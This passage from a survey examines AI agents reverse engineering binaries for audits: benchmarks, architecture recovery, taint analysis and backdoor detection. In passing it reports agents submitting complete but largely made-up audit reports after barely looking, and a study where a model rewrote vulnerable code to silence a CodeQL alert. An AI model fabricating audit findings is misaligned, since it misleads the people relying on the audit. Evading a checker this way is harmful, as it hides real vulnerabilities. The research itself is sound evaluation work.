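Astra solved 260 of the 262 binaries (99.2%) at least once in four attempts, but 126 of its 1,048 attempts failed. It succeeded four times on 191 binaries, three times on 33, twice on 23, once on 13 and never on 2. In the 69 cases with mixed results, the private grader identifies the correct submissions, but a user without the grader needs another way to identify them.

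The simplest method of choosing is a vote, in which the user accepts the most common answer. Spence and colleagues did not test this or any other method, but their counts allow a rough estimate. If correct submissions always agree with each other, a vote gives the right result for the 224 binaries with at least three correct attempts, and for the 23 with two correct attempts if the two wrong ones differ. That is 224 to 247 of the 262 binaries, or 85% to 94%, compared with 88% for a single attempt. Voting gains nothing if an agent tends to repeat the same mistake.

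Testing the submissions is more promising when the user has something to test them against. The user of a compressor can pack a few files, run each decoder and see which one gives the files back. A malware cleanup tool is harder to test, because the user would need to know what the malware had changed. A prose audit report is harder still. If one of four reports on the benefits calculator mentions the code 77 rule, its absence from the other three is no evidence against it, so the user should look at the address.

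### Comparisons with human analysts

In April 2026, human experts were still well ahead of AI models. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 432 small programs, each of which encrypts an input and accepts it only if the result matches a stored value. The programs combine 48 standard ciphers with three insecure ways of handling the key and three levels of difficulty. A model earned 25 points each for naming the cipher, extracting the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and recovering the accepted input. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 64.03 points out of 100 and recovered the input in 59% of cases, counting the best of three attempts on each program. A team of three human experts scored 92.19 working only on programs at the hardest level, so the gap at equal difficulty was probably larger.

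Naming a standard cipher tests recognition, and familiarity with the cipher makes the rest of the task easier. Chen and colleagues reimplemented all 48 programs by hand to reduce contamination, but Spence and colleagues classify 39 of them as slight modifications of open-source projects. The programs are also short, averaging about 530 lines.

A result like this goes out of date within months. In the public setting of SRE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 3.8% of gradable binaries, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.5%, and GPT-6 Astra then solved 82.3%. On 1 September 2026, the Vals AI leaderboard still ranked Sol first and did not yet include Astra.

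By October, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, had found that three models did as well as strong human analysts, although on a much narrower test. They gave nine models two small binaries that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. One, RPC, has its own network protocol and generates passwords from the current time, which makes them guessable. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with a flaw that exposes the administrator's password hash. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs. Each model wrote five reports on each binary, and GPT-5.1 scored every report on seven yes-or-no questions about what the model had understood. Three people checked 200 of GPT-5.1's decisions, and 94.5% matched their consensus.

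The comparison group for each binary was the ten people with the highest scores relative to the time they took. Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, because failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equally good. The test assumes that a model's true average score is at least one point below the human average, and the model passes if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. As a group, for example, the three commercial models averaged 0.43 points below the humans on Secrets. The lower confidence limit for the difference was −0.92, which is above −1, so the group passed. On RPC, the group averaged 1.50 points below the humans, with a lower limit of −2.21, and failed.

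| | RPC (of 7) | Secrets (of 7) | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 | No |

The three successful models needed about 11 minutes per binary, while the best humans averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. This speed advantage is large enough to matter even if the scores are somewhat generous, which they may be. The source code of both binaries was public before some of the models finished training, so those models could have scored higher by recognizing it. The humans were the fastest good performers among 48 volunteers, which is a lower standard than the best professional analysts. A tolerance of one point in seven is also wide for an audit, because the missed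 point could be a backdoor.

### How agents move through a program

Doria and colleagues also recorded which functions the humans and the three successful models opened, and in what order. The humans mostly followed the program's structure, moving from a function to the ones it calls and back. On RPC, a median of 82% of the models' moves were jumps between functions at different depths in the program with no direct call between them, compared with 7% for the humans. Only 8% of the models' function views were repeat visits, compared with 86% for the humans. Both groups still saw about nine tenths of the functions in each binary. The humans renamed functions and left comments as they learned more, while in the best agent runs the models never used the editing tools and kept everything in the context window.

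The models opened fewer functions when the code was easier to read. In another experiment, the tools returned the original source code instead of decompiled code. The share of functions that the three models opened fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, while their scores hardly changed. Skipping functions is efficient for answering seven known questions, but it is a serious weakness in an audit that claims to have found everything, because an agent cannot report a rule in a function it never opened. The log of tool calls shows which functions an agent opened, so anyone who is told that a program does not contain something should ask for the log.

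Some failures in the log were cruder. Seventeen runs scored zero, and in 12 of them the agent made at most two meaningful tool calls, then delivered a complete but largely made-up report. All of these came from open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Some of the weaker models could understand the code but not navigate it. When Gemma 4 received the entire decompiled RPC program at once, its score rose from 3.2 to 6.8.

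### From 17,000 lines to millions

Reading nearly everything once works only if the program fits into the agent's context window. Doria and colleagues measured how often 4,000 Windows and Linux binaries would fit into a window of one million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The decompiled code was too long for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications, and assembly takes up about twice as much space. The sample leaves out applications built on frameworks such as Electron, which hide the program's own code. Even when a program fits, the agent may still not understand it.

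SRE-Bench's programs probably fit within this limit. At roughly ten tokens per line, 17,000 lines of source code come to 170,000 tokens. Decompiled code is longer, but it would fit even at several times that length. A system of a million lines would need about ten million tokens, so an agent would have to choose what to read and remember what it had found. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that their programs don't include systems this large, and that writing larger ones from scratch would be very expensive.

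Size matters less for existence claims, since the agent needs to understand only the relevant part of the program. A phone's software is far larger than anything in SRE-Bench, but Astra found a flaw in a modern, fully updated mobile device by reverse engineering the relevant system components, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular. The flaw let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

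Claims about a whole system are much more sensitive to size. A simplified calculation treats a million-line system as 59 parts, each as large as an average SRE-Bench program. If an agent understands each part correctly with probability 0.88, independently of the others, the chance that it understands all 59 is 0.88⁵⁹, or about 0.05%. If the probability per part is 0.99, the chance is about 55%. The true figure could be higher, because real parts would differ in difficulty and the agent's mistakes would tend to cluster. It could also be lower, because the calculation assumes that understanding every part is enough, and some of what a large system does depends on how its parts work together.

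## Reconstructing architecture and design intent

A program's architecture is the arrangement of its parts, but engineers use the word for three different things. The architecture as built is the program's actual parts and the connections between them. The architecture as documented is the arrangement shown in its diagrams and manuals. The architecture as intended is what the designers wanted and why.

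Suppose the code that writes letters in the invented benefits calculator directly calls the code that computes payments. An engineer can confirm this by finding the call in the binary. But the vendor's diagram may show every such request passing through a logging module. The designers may have planned the log and dropped it to save time, or the diagram may describe an earlier version. The binary would be the same in both cases, so it can establish only the architecture as built, not what the designers intended.

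Architecture models are often incomplete, outdated, inconsistent or missing, according to *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (2026), which deals with robot software. The reasons behind a design are even harder to find. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 63 changes to five open-source Java projects. They found the goal of 61 changes, but an explanation of why the change was needed for only 34. Of the 253 sentences giving any kind of reason, 232 were in issue reports, pull requests and commit messages. Only 15 (6%) were source code comments, which a compiler discards. An agent that explains why a stripped binary has a certain design is therefore usually guessing the reason from the design itself.

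### From dependencies to named modules

Architecture recovery usually starts from source code. A static analysis tool extracts a dependency graph, with a node for each file and an arrow from file A to file B if A uses something defined in B. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional tool for this step because a language model might invent connections or give a different graph each time. The graph is also much shorter than the code. For the parser generator ANTLR 4, it takes up 56,000 tokens, compared with 653,000 for the source. But static analysis can miss a call whose target the program chooses only when it runs, and an arrow doesn't show what data, if any, passes along it.

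The next step is to group files that depend heavily on each other into modules. Counting arrows works badly because nearly every file may use the same error log without having anything else in common. Kobayashi, Kamimura and colleagues (2013), in *Feature-Gathering Dependency-Based Software Clustering Using Dedication and Modularity*, therefore give the arrow from A to B a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of files that depend on B. The arrow to an address formatter used only by the letter-writing file has a weight of 1, while each arrow to an error log used by 50 files has a weight of 0.02. The algorithm then looks for groups whose internal arrows have more total weight than chance would predict.

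Finally, a language model reads the files in each group, names the group and describes what it does. These names and descriptions make the result much easier to use, and a program can check part of it. In *Litmus* (2026), a model drafts a diagram of a system's components, and a conventional program compares every connection with the calls in the code. This check can catch an invented connection, but not a wrong description of a component's purpose.

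A stripped binary doesn't record which source file each function came from, so the tool has to group the functions itself. *Trim My View* (Arasteh, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot firmware by dividing the binary into parts, decompiling the functions and having a model summarize them. *BinXSight* (2026) splits a binary into a hierarchy of modules and combines their summaries into a description of the whole program. Errors in the decompiled code can carry over into these summaries, so accuracy measured on source code probably overstates accuracy on binaries.

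### Two correct answers that score zero

Suppose a small version of the benefits calculator has six source files. Housing benefit has `housing_input`, `housing_rules` and `housing_letter`, and disability benefit has three matching files. One engineer groups the files into two modules, one for each benefit. Another groups them into three, for input, rules and letters. Both groupings are correct. Grouping by benefit helps a city that is about to change its housing rules, while grouping by task helps someone find all the code that reads claimants' files.

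Researchers usually score a recovered grouping by comparing it with a reference that people made. A standard measure is MoJoFM, which counts corrections. One correction either moves a file to another group (or a new one) or joins two groups. If m(C, A) is the smallest number of corrections that turns the recovered grouping C into the reference A, then

MoJoFM(C, A) = 1 − m(C, A) / max m(X, A),

where the maximum is over all possible groupings X of the same files.

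Suppose a tool groups housing input with housing rules, disability input with disability rules, and the two letter files together. An engineer can turn this into the grouping by benefit with two corrections, by moving `housing_letter` to the housing group and joining the leftover `disability_letter` to the disability group. No grouping of these six files needs more than four corrections, so the tool scores 1 − 2/4 = 50%. The other engineer's grouping by task needs all four to become the grouping by benefit, three moves and a join, so it scores 0%.

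| Grouping | Score against grouping by benefit | Score against grouping by task |
|---|---|---|
| By benefit | 100% | 0% |
| By task | 0% | 100% |
| The tool's mixture | 50% | 50% |

Real programs are less extreme but have the same problem. Kobayashi and colleagues studied a data mining product made by Fujitsu. Its packages mostly follow technical layers, and its developers also grouped the code by feature for the study. The developers' feature grouping scored only 73.6% when measured against the packages. The researchers' algorithm produced a grouping that scored 81.4% against the features and 68.6% against the packages. An accuracy figure for a recovered architecture therefore means little unless the reference is stated. An auditor who has no reference should at least state what the grouping is for.

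### How close language models come

*Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could improve the way existing tools group files into modules. The system, SemRef, first has the model split modules that mix several functions and merge modules that contain a single file. It then looks for files that depend more strongly on another module than on their own, and the model decides whether to move them. After that, it arranges the modules in a hierarchy and keeps revising until a full round brings no changes.

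The team ran ten recovery tools on nine programs with published reference architectures, and SemRef revised all 90 results. The average MoJoFM score rose from 39% to 67%. On average, SemRef removed 43% of the corrections that still separated a grouping from its reference. It also closed 18% to 33% of the remaining gap on four other similarity measures. Chromium, the largest program, has 11.7 million lines of code, and revising its architecture cost $2.72. SemRef can handle a program this large because the model works from summaries instead of reading everything at once.

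The researchers got the 67% by using the references to choose which level of SemRef's output to score, which an auditor without a reference couldn't do. SemRef produces a hierarchy, while the references are flat lists of modules, so the researchers scored the level whose number of modules was closest to the reference's. The average score was 57% using only the top level and 63% using only the lowest. The model may also have seen some of the references in training. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between projects on four of the five measures, including those whose references appeared after the model's training data ended, but nine projects are too few to rule this out.

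The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, for most of the work. When they started from the best existing tool, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 raised the share of corrections removed only slightly, from 40% to between 42% and 44%. The reference architecture may partly explain the small gain. For Bash, a program that runs typed commands, the reference has one module called "general", while SemRef put some of that module's files into separate modules for executing commands and managing paths. The researchers consider this division reasonable too, but MoJoFM counts it as a mistake.

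Another system, ArchAgent, seems much more accurate, but its score may be inflated. In *ArchAgent*, Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) had the system draw architecture diagrams for eight large public projects. Thirty experienced engineers compared every layer, component and connection with the project's published architecture document. ArchAgent averaged an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for DeepWiki, an existing documentation tool. However, ArchAgent takes a project's documentation as input along with its code, so it could have copied part of the answer. The projects are also well known, so they may have been in the model's training data. Finally, the score measures agreement with the documented architecture, so if a published diagram were out of date, a tool that repeated its errors would score higher than one that described the code correctly.

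A second experiment by Pan and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Each engineer judged diagrams of a company repository that they had chosen and helped write. Giving the model information about the repository's internal dependencies and its dependencies on other services raised the average score by 0.11 with one model and by 0.07 with another. This supports extracting the dependency graph before asking a model to interpret the code, but it doesn't show how accurate the diagrams would be for a program that no one at the buyer's company wrote.

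### Rebuilding 29 libraries from their descriptions

To test whether recovered design documents contain enough information to be useful, Sas and colleagues had an agent rebuild programs from them. Comparing the documents with a reference wouldn't show this. A language model first received a dependency graph and project files such as the README, and wrote three documents: a statement of what the program's owners and users want, a list of requirements, and an architecture description.

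GPT-6 Luna first rated the documents that three other models had written for 1,000 repositories. It scored each document from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores from three runs.

| Model that wrote the documents | Correctness | Clarity | Internal consistency | Median length of architecture description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 786 words |
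| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1,739 words |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1,868 words |

The worst model scored 0.9 points below the best on correctness but only 0.2 below on clarity, so a reader who judged the documents by their clarity would hardly notice the difference in correctness. The scores are useful mainly for comparison, because nobody calibrated them against human ratings, and the judge saw the same graph and project files as the writers rather than the full source code.

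Statements of what owners and users want scored highest of the three document types, even though Sas and colleagues say nobody can recover the original intent from code. They asked the judge whether the code supports each statement, so a high score means the intent is plausible but doesn't show that anyone had it. Requirements about qualities such as speed and security scored much lower than requirements about what the program does, probably because dependency graphs and project files rarely contain targets for those qualities.

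For the rebuilding experiment, the researchers used 29 small Python libraries and documents written by Gemma and Qwen. The agent received either the statement of intent alone or the statement with the requirements and the architecture description. In both conditions, it also had 30% of the library's tests and a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests use. The researchers kept the other 70% for grading. They ran each combination of library, condition and document writer three times, and 340 runs produced valid results.

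The rebuilt libraries passed an average of 33.7% of the held-out tests with the statement of intent alone and 35.8% with all three documents. The difference of 2.1 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.16, 95% confidence interval −1.6 to 5.8).

The structure of the rebuilt libraries did change. The researchers compared each library's modules with those in the original, excluding modules the agent already knew from the list. The F1 score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 (p = 0.005), and 17 of 24 libraries came closer to the original. Five other libraries had no modules left to compare. Most of the gain came from the agent recreating more of the original modules, 63% rather than 51%.

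This gain may be smaller for a stripped binary, because the module score depends on names and the documents contain names from the source code. A separate measure ignores module names and checks whether the same functions and classes are grouped together. It fell from 0.92 to 0.88, which is not a significant change. Sas and colleagues argue that the agent did more than copy names, because the gain was no larger when the documents named more of the modules, but their data are too noisy to settle this.

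The documents thus conveyed some real information about how the libraries were organized, but several extra pages of requirements and architecture had no detectable effect on whether the rebuilt code worked. The experiment can't show how much information about behavior the documents contained, because a stronger agent might have made better use of them. The agent used up its 1,000 steps in 69% of runs and passed only about half of even the tests it could see. An auditor can reasonably use such a document to decide which part of a program to examine, but needs separate evidence before relying on its description of what the program does.

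### What a module is for

An agent that correctly describes what a module does will often also say what the module is for. The Fiat 500X, a diesel car, shows how far the code can support such a claim. Its catalyst traps nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases, and the engine computer must regularly purge the catalyst. Purging burns extra fuel and produces soot, which wears out the particulate filter. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues found that the software does this less often starting 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts.

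That rule could serve to save fuel and spare the filter on long drives. It could also serve to keep the exhaust clean only for as long as an official emissions test lasts, which in Europe was then about 20 minutes. Both purposes lead to the same timer. In terms of probability,

P(cheating | code) / P(saving | code) = [P(code | cheating) / P(code | saving)] × [P(cheating) / P(saving)].

If designers with either purpose were equally likely to write this code, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the code doesn't change the odds. Details can change them. This rule uses only time, whereas a designer who wanted to protect the filter would have good reason to use the measured amount of soot. But a designer with an innocent purpose might also choose a timer if they were in a hurry.

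The best evidence about purpose came from outside the binary. Contag and colleagues obtained technical documentation for the Bosch engine computer from websites for people who modify cars. It describes two sets of purging rules, one labeled for the "homologation cycle" (the official approval test) and the other for "real driving". Those labels make the innocent explanation much less likely. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesel cars contain no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That could be literally true of this code, because a timer runs the same way in a laboratory and on the road.

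Labels can also mislead. An agent that trusted the function names in the documentation for Volkswagen's engine software would have described a device for cheating on emissions tests as a noise feature, because the documentation calls it the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Early versions switched the function off after a set time or number of engine revolutions, which would suit a diesel engine that needs to run more quietly after starting. From May 2007, the software could also compare the distance driven over time with stored profiles, eventually seven of them. Several closely match official emissions tests, which noise control has no obvious need for. When a drive no longer fits any profile, the software can change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas it sends back into the engine.

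Even a convincing account of what the software does may leave the legal question open. The US definition of an illegal defeat device exempts functions needed to protect the car from damage or accidents, so a regulator has to examine the justification as well as the code. An agent that audited the Fiat could report that purging becomes less frequent after 1,600 seconds and cite an address in the code as evidence, but a claim about the reason for that rule would need separate support. Responsibility is a further question, because Bosch wrote the software and the carmakers set many of its values.

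## Tracing where data goes

A diagram of the benefits calculator can show that its payment module calls its letter module, but not whether that call passes along a claimant's national identity number. To find out, an auditor has to trace the number through the program, a technique known as taint analysis.

### The identity number in a dozen lines

A source is a point where the data of interest enters the program, and a sink is a point where its arrival would matter. In a privacy audit of the calculator, the source is the instruction that reads the identity number, and the sinks are the instructions that send data over the network. The analysis marks the number as tainted, then marks everything the program copies or computes from it. A sanitizer is an operation that makes the data harmless, such as discarding all but the last two digits. The analysis does not mark its result.

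Security testers use the same method to look for attacks. *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives `recv` (which reads from the network) as an example of a source and `system` (which runs a command) as an example of a sink. The backdoor in dnsmasq was a flow of this kind, from a network packet to a shell command.

Here is the relevant part of the invented calculator, as its programmers might have written it.

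```
 1  void write_file(char *s)  { fputs(s, archive); }
 2  void post_vendor(char *s) { send(vendor, s, strlen(s), 0); }
 3  struct output { void (*save)(char *); void (*report)(char *); };
 4  struct output outputs = { write_file, post_vendor };
 5
 6  void finish(struct claim *c, struct output *out) {
 7      char tail[3], line[80];
 8      char *id = c->national_id;
 9      last_two_digits(tail, id);
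10      print_receipt(tail);
11      snprintf(line, 80, "%s;%d", id, c->payment);
12      out->report(line);
13  }
```

Line 8 is the source, so `id` is tainted. Line 9 is a sanitizer, which leaves `tail` clean but doesn't change `id`. Line 11 writes the whole number into `line`, which becomes tainted too. Line 12 is an indirect call, which runs whichever function has its address in the `report` slot of the table `out`. If the caller passed in the table from line 4, that slot holds `post_vendor`, which hands the text to `send`, and the identity number reaches the vendor.

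In a stripped binary, a decompiler might show line 12 as `(**(code **)(param_2 + 8))(local_58)`. Each address takes eight bytes, so `+ 8` means the second slot in the table. Suppose an agent finds the right table but reads the first slot. It continues into `write_file`, sees that this function only writes to the local disk, and reports that the number never leaves the city's computers. Every other step of its trace is correct, and nothing looks out of place because both functions take a piece of text and return nothing.

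### Soundness and precision

Let F be the set of flows that can really occur in a program and R the set that an analysis reports. The analysis is sound if F ⊆ R, meaning that it misses no real flow, and fully precise if R ⊆ F, meaning that it reports no false one. Researchers usually measure how close a tool comes:

precision = |F ∩ R| / |R|, recall = |F ∩ R| / |F|.

Recall is the share of real data flows that a tool detects. A tool can have 100% recall on a benchmark and still be unsound, because soundness requires it to detect every flow in every program it accepts.

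No algorithm can be both sound and fully precise for all programs, since no algorithm can always decide whether a program will ever reach a given line. Designers of conventional tools must therefore choose which errors to accept. One way to stay sound that needs little computation is to treat a claimant's whole record as one item. The identity number then taints the payment amount, and the tool reports a leak whenever the program sends out a payment. Tracking each field separately avoids this false alarm but takes more computation. Precise analysis of a large application can take hours and tens of gigabytes of memory, according to *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026).

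*Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off between missing correct functions and including wrong ones at a single indirect call in the web server nginx. The call uses one of three slots that hold the same type of function. The program's modules put 25 functions into that slot and 16 into the other two. An analysis that follows function addresses through memory loses track of them in an array and finds none of the 25. Matching by type finds all 25 but also the 16 wrong ones, for a precision of 61%. SEA, a tool that asks a language model to match callers with functions, finds all 25 but adds 17 wrong ones. It had the original function names, but functions in all three slots have names ending in `create_conf`.

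Many practical tools give up soundness where a program calls a library. They don't analyze the library's code, and rely instead on handwritten summaries of how each function passes data along. If a summary is missing or incomplete, the tool misses the flow without warning. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, had a language model make ordinary-looking changes to vulnerable code that CodeQL, the analyzer behind GitHub's code scanning, had flagged. With three attempts per flow, the alert disappeared for 26% of 172 flows although the vulnerability was still there. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that there is no flow.

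### What the language model contributes

Conventional analyzers are limited largely by a lack of information about what code is for. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) describes a CodeQL query that finds sensitive data by looking for revealing variable names, which stripped binaries don't have. A language model can often infer from the surrounding code that a function reads a password or sends a message.

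In IRIS (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2025), a language model labels library functions as sources or sinks, CodeQL searches for paths between them, and the model reviews the paths to remove false alarms. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 vulnerabilities in a Java benchmark, compared with 27 for CodeQL. A later system, QLCoder, has an agent write the entire CodeQL query. In its developers' tests, giving the agent unrestricted access to a tool for compiling and running queries made the results worse, because the agent overused the tool.

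LATTE, built by Liu, Sun and colleagues, decompiles a binary and asks a model which functions are sinks. A conventional analysis then works backward from each sink through the calls and data that lead to it. LATTE keeps the chains that contain a source and shows them to the model one function at a time. It found 37 previously unknown bugs in the firmware of real devices.

In *LLMDFA* (2024), the model does more of the tracing itself. It writes small programs that find sources and sinks, follows data through individual functions with the help of worked examples, and uses a logic solver to check whether the program can take a given path. A path that requires a claimant to be both over 65 and under 18, for example, is impossible.

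LLMDFA explores every path, which takes a lot of computation. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by starting from a source and opening another function only when the data passes into it. It stores its findings about each function for reuse. A parser rejects any claimed flow that runs against the order of execution, and the model checks the complete path for contradictory conditions. On 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines, RepoAudit reported 40 real bugs and 11 false ones, a precision of 78%, at an average cost of $2.54 and 26 minutes per project. Without the two checks, false reports rose to 38. However, RepoAudit follows data through at most four functions, so it can't be sound.

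A model can also write the function summaries that conventional tools need, and Kishor and colleagues found a way to check them. In one example, a function takes a web request and a log, and returns an error message or nothing. The model summarizes this as request data flowing into the log. For the summary to be sound, three other flows must be impossible: from the request to the returned value, from the log to the returned value, and from the log to the request. The checker rules out the first two because the returned value is always a constant. It then examines the functions that this one calls and confirms that log data never reaches the request.

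They applied this to six Go programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5's summaries of 2,535 functions. The checker proved 93% of the cases sound. In about 2% it found no missing flow, but the code used language features that it can't fully analyze, and in 5% it couldn't complete the proof. Three of the programs had been too complex for the conventional analysis to finish within 30 minutes. With the summaries, analysis and checking together took less than four minutes for each. The checker needs source code, so a city that has only the binary of its calculator can't use it directly.

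### Results on whole repositories and apps

RepoAudit did much worse in a broader comparison. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) tested it on 110 known memory flaws in C and C++ projects. RepoAudit found only two, even with the newer model GPT-5.4. CodeQL found 15 but issued 1,131 warnings. Two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found 60% on average with a precision of 32%, counting only the known flaws as correct.

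The main difficulty was knowing what to trace. Fifty of the flaws are memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. To find one, a tool has to recognize the functions that reserve and release memory, and large projects often define their own. The researchers repeated the test after giving the tools an exact list of these functions.

| Tool | Leaks found, of 50 | Leaks found with the exact list |
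|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 48 |

If an agent running a privacy audit doesn't recognize the vendor's own function for sending messages, it will miss every data flow that ends there. A reviewer should therefore ask for the agent's list of sources and sinks before reading any of its traces.

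Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran model-based and conventional tools on 24 current open-source projects and modules. Of 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false, according to labels that Codex assigned and people spot-checked. Most of the false warnings (3,734) came from misjudging what a point in the program does, for instance by treating a harmless function as a sink. The model-based tools cost up to $1,248 for one project and ran for up to 77 hours, both with older models.

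Language models look much better on decompiled Android apps. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Flash explore the 190 small test apps in DroidBench and kept the data flows it reported in at least two of three runs. Its precision was 0.96 and recall 0.95, compared with 0.83 and 0.42 for the conventional analyzer FlowDroid in its default configuration. DroidBench is an old public benchmark, so Gemini may have seen it in training.

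The team's test on five real apps is smaller, but its results are harder to attribute to Gemini having memorized the answers. Gemini reported 17 flows that FlowDroid hadn't found. Two experts reverse engineered the apps and confirmed 16 of them, but the other didn't exist. Gemini also missed several flows that FlowDroid reported. The majority rule discarded some real flows, so an auditor who cares about missed flows shouldn't discard a finding just because it appeared in only one run.

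### Where a trace breaks

The error at line 12 of the calculator is common in practice. In *ICALL-BENCH*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to list the possible targets of every indirect call in 100 stripped binaries, made from 50 real programs averaging about 75,000 lines. They ran the programs on many generated inputs and recorded which functions each call reached. They also planted calls whose complete list of targets they knew, and decoy functions that no indirect call could reach. An agent succeeded on a binary only if it missed no recorded target, added no false target to a planted call and chose no decoy.

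| Model | Binaries without a detectable error | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 33 min | $12.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 43 min | $12.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 46% | 41 min | $0.24 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 25% | 111 min | $0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% | 94 min | $0.81 |

These figures are upper limits, because the recordings don't include every possible target. Even so, the agents did far better than BinDSA, a leading conventional analyzer, which made at least one error on every binary. In the cases that defeated every agent, agents repeatedly recognized that a call used a table but chose the wrong table or slot. Letting agents run the binaries and search the internet didn't reliably help. It raised DeepSeek's success rate by 11 points but lowered Sol's by 10, partly because Sol spent its effort on public source code instead of the binary. Some agents that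 could run the program became too cautious and listed only the targets they had seen it call.

Li, Wu and colleagues improved a conventional analysis by using a model only for calls that fixed rules couldn't resolve. Recall rose from 0.77 to 0.98, while the average number of candidate targets per call fell from 25.9 to 5.2. Their method relies on debugging information, which vendors usually remove before shipping a program.

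Data can also leave one program and continue in another. Suppose the calculator saves the identity number in a database, and a separate program uploads the database to the vendor every night. A trace of the calculator ends at the database, so to find the upload, an auditor has to treat the database as a sink for one program and a source for the other, and match the two by table name. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) proposes a similar search for device firmware, in which agents look for input from files, environment variables and web requests, and trace it through the separate programs on the device. Tests of such flows are still limited. Gemini did well on flows between the components of a single Android app, but Miazzo and colleagues left out flows between apps because neither tool supported them.

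Sometimes the missing step is in a configuration file. If the calculator reads the vendor's address from a settings file, the binary shows only that the number goes to whatever address the file contains. To name a particular server, an auditor must have seen the file used on the city's computers. A tool that reads only the configuration has the reverse problem. *λ_A* (2026) describes a checker for AI agents' configuration files whose warnings were right 54% of the time, and 96% of the time when it could also read the accompanying code. Programs that download part of their code at run time are harder still, and both models that Miazzo and colleagues tested scored zero on the DroidBench cases with this feature.

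An agent may fill a gap in a trace with a plausible guess. It may see `save_claim(id)`, assume from the name that the function stores the ID locally, and never read its code. The agent's log will show that it skipped the function. When a program calls a function indirectly through a table of addresses, the agent should also show which instruction put that function's address in the table.

### "Server A" and "only server A"

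One complete path is enough to support the claim that the identity number reaches server A. To support the claim that it reaches only server A, an audit must account for every copy of the number, every way out of the program and every path between them.

Small error rates compound over many calls. Suppose an agent resolves each indirect call correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It has a 99.8% chance of getting both calls right on a two-call path to server A, but only about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 calls in the whole program right. Most of those calls don't involve the identity number, so the "only" claim could be true despite an error, but the agent's analysis would no longer be good evidence for it.

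Information can also leave a program without being copied, which researchers call an implicit flow. If the calculator contacts server B only when the identity number begins with 7, the contact reveals the first digit even though the program never sends it. Gemini found most of the implicit flows in DroidBench, while FlowDroid found none. The proofs by Kishor and colleagues don't cover implicit flows, so a program could pass their check and still reveal the digit.

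An agent's claim that data goes only to certain places is more credible if the agent starts from a conservative analysis. This analysis lists every place where tainted data might leave the program, including many false alarms, and the agent has to give a reason for each one it dismisses. Li, Wu and colleagues apply a similar rule to indirect calls. Their system removes a possible target only if it has evidence that excludes it, and failing to find a path to the target isn't enough.

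## Missed problems, false alarms and hostile software

An auditor can miss a real problem or report one that doesn't exist. The detection rate, d, is the share of problematic programs in which the auditor finds the problem. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of clean programs in which the auditor reports a problem anyway. What a city should conclude from an alarm or a clean report depends on both rates and on the base rate, b, the share of audited programs that have a problem. Researchers can measure d and f on test programs, but b depends on the software the city buys, and usually nobody knows it.

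### Backdoors in four servers

Unlike SRE-Bench, BinaryAudit includes clean programs, so it can measure a false alarm rate. Grabowski and colleagues built the benchmark around the backdoors they had planted in lighttpd and dnsmasq, and added two more programs: Dropbear, which handles remote logins, and Sozu, which spreads web traffic over several machines. Of the 33 tasks, 19 involve a planted problem, eight use clean programs, and six only test whether an agent can operate Ghidra and Radare2. In 13 of the 19, the agent has to give the address of the function that contains the backdoor, so it gets no credit for just guessing that a backdoor exists. In the remaining six of those 19, the agent is given several binaries and has to identify which ones contain the problem.

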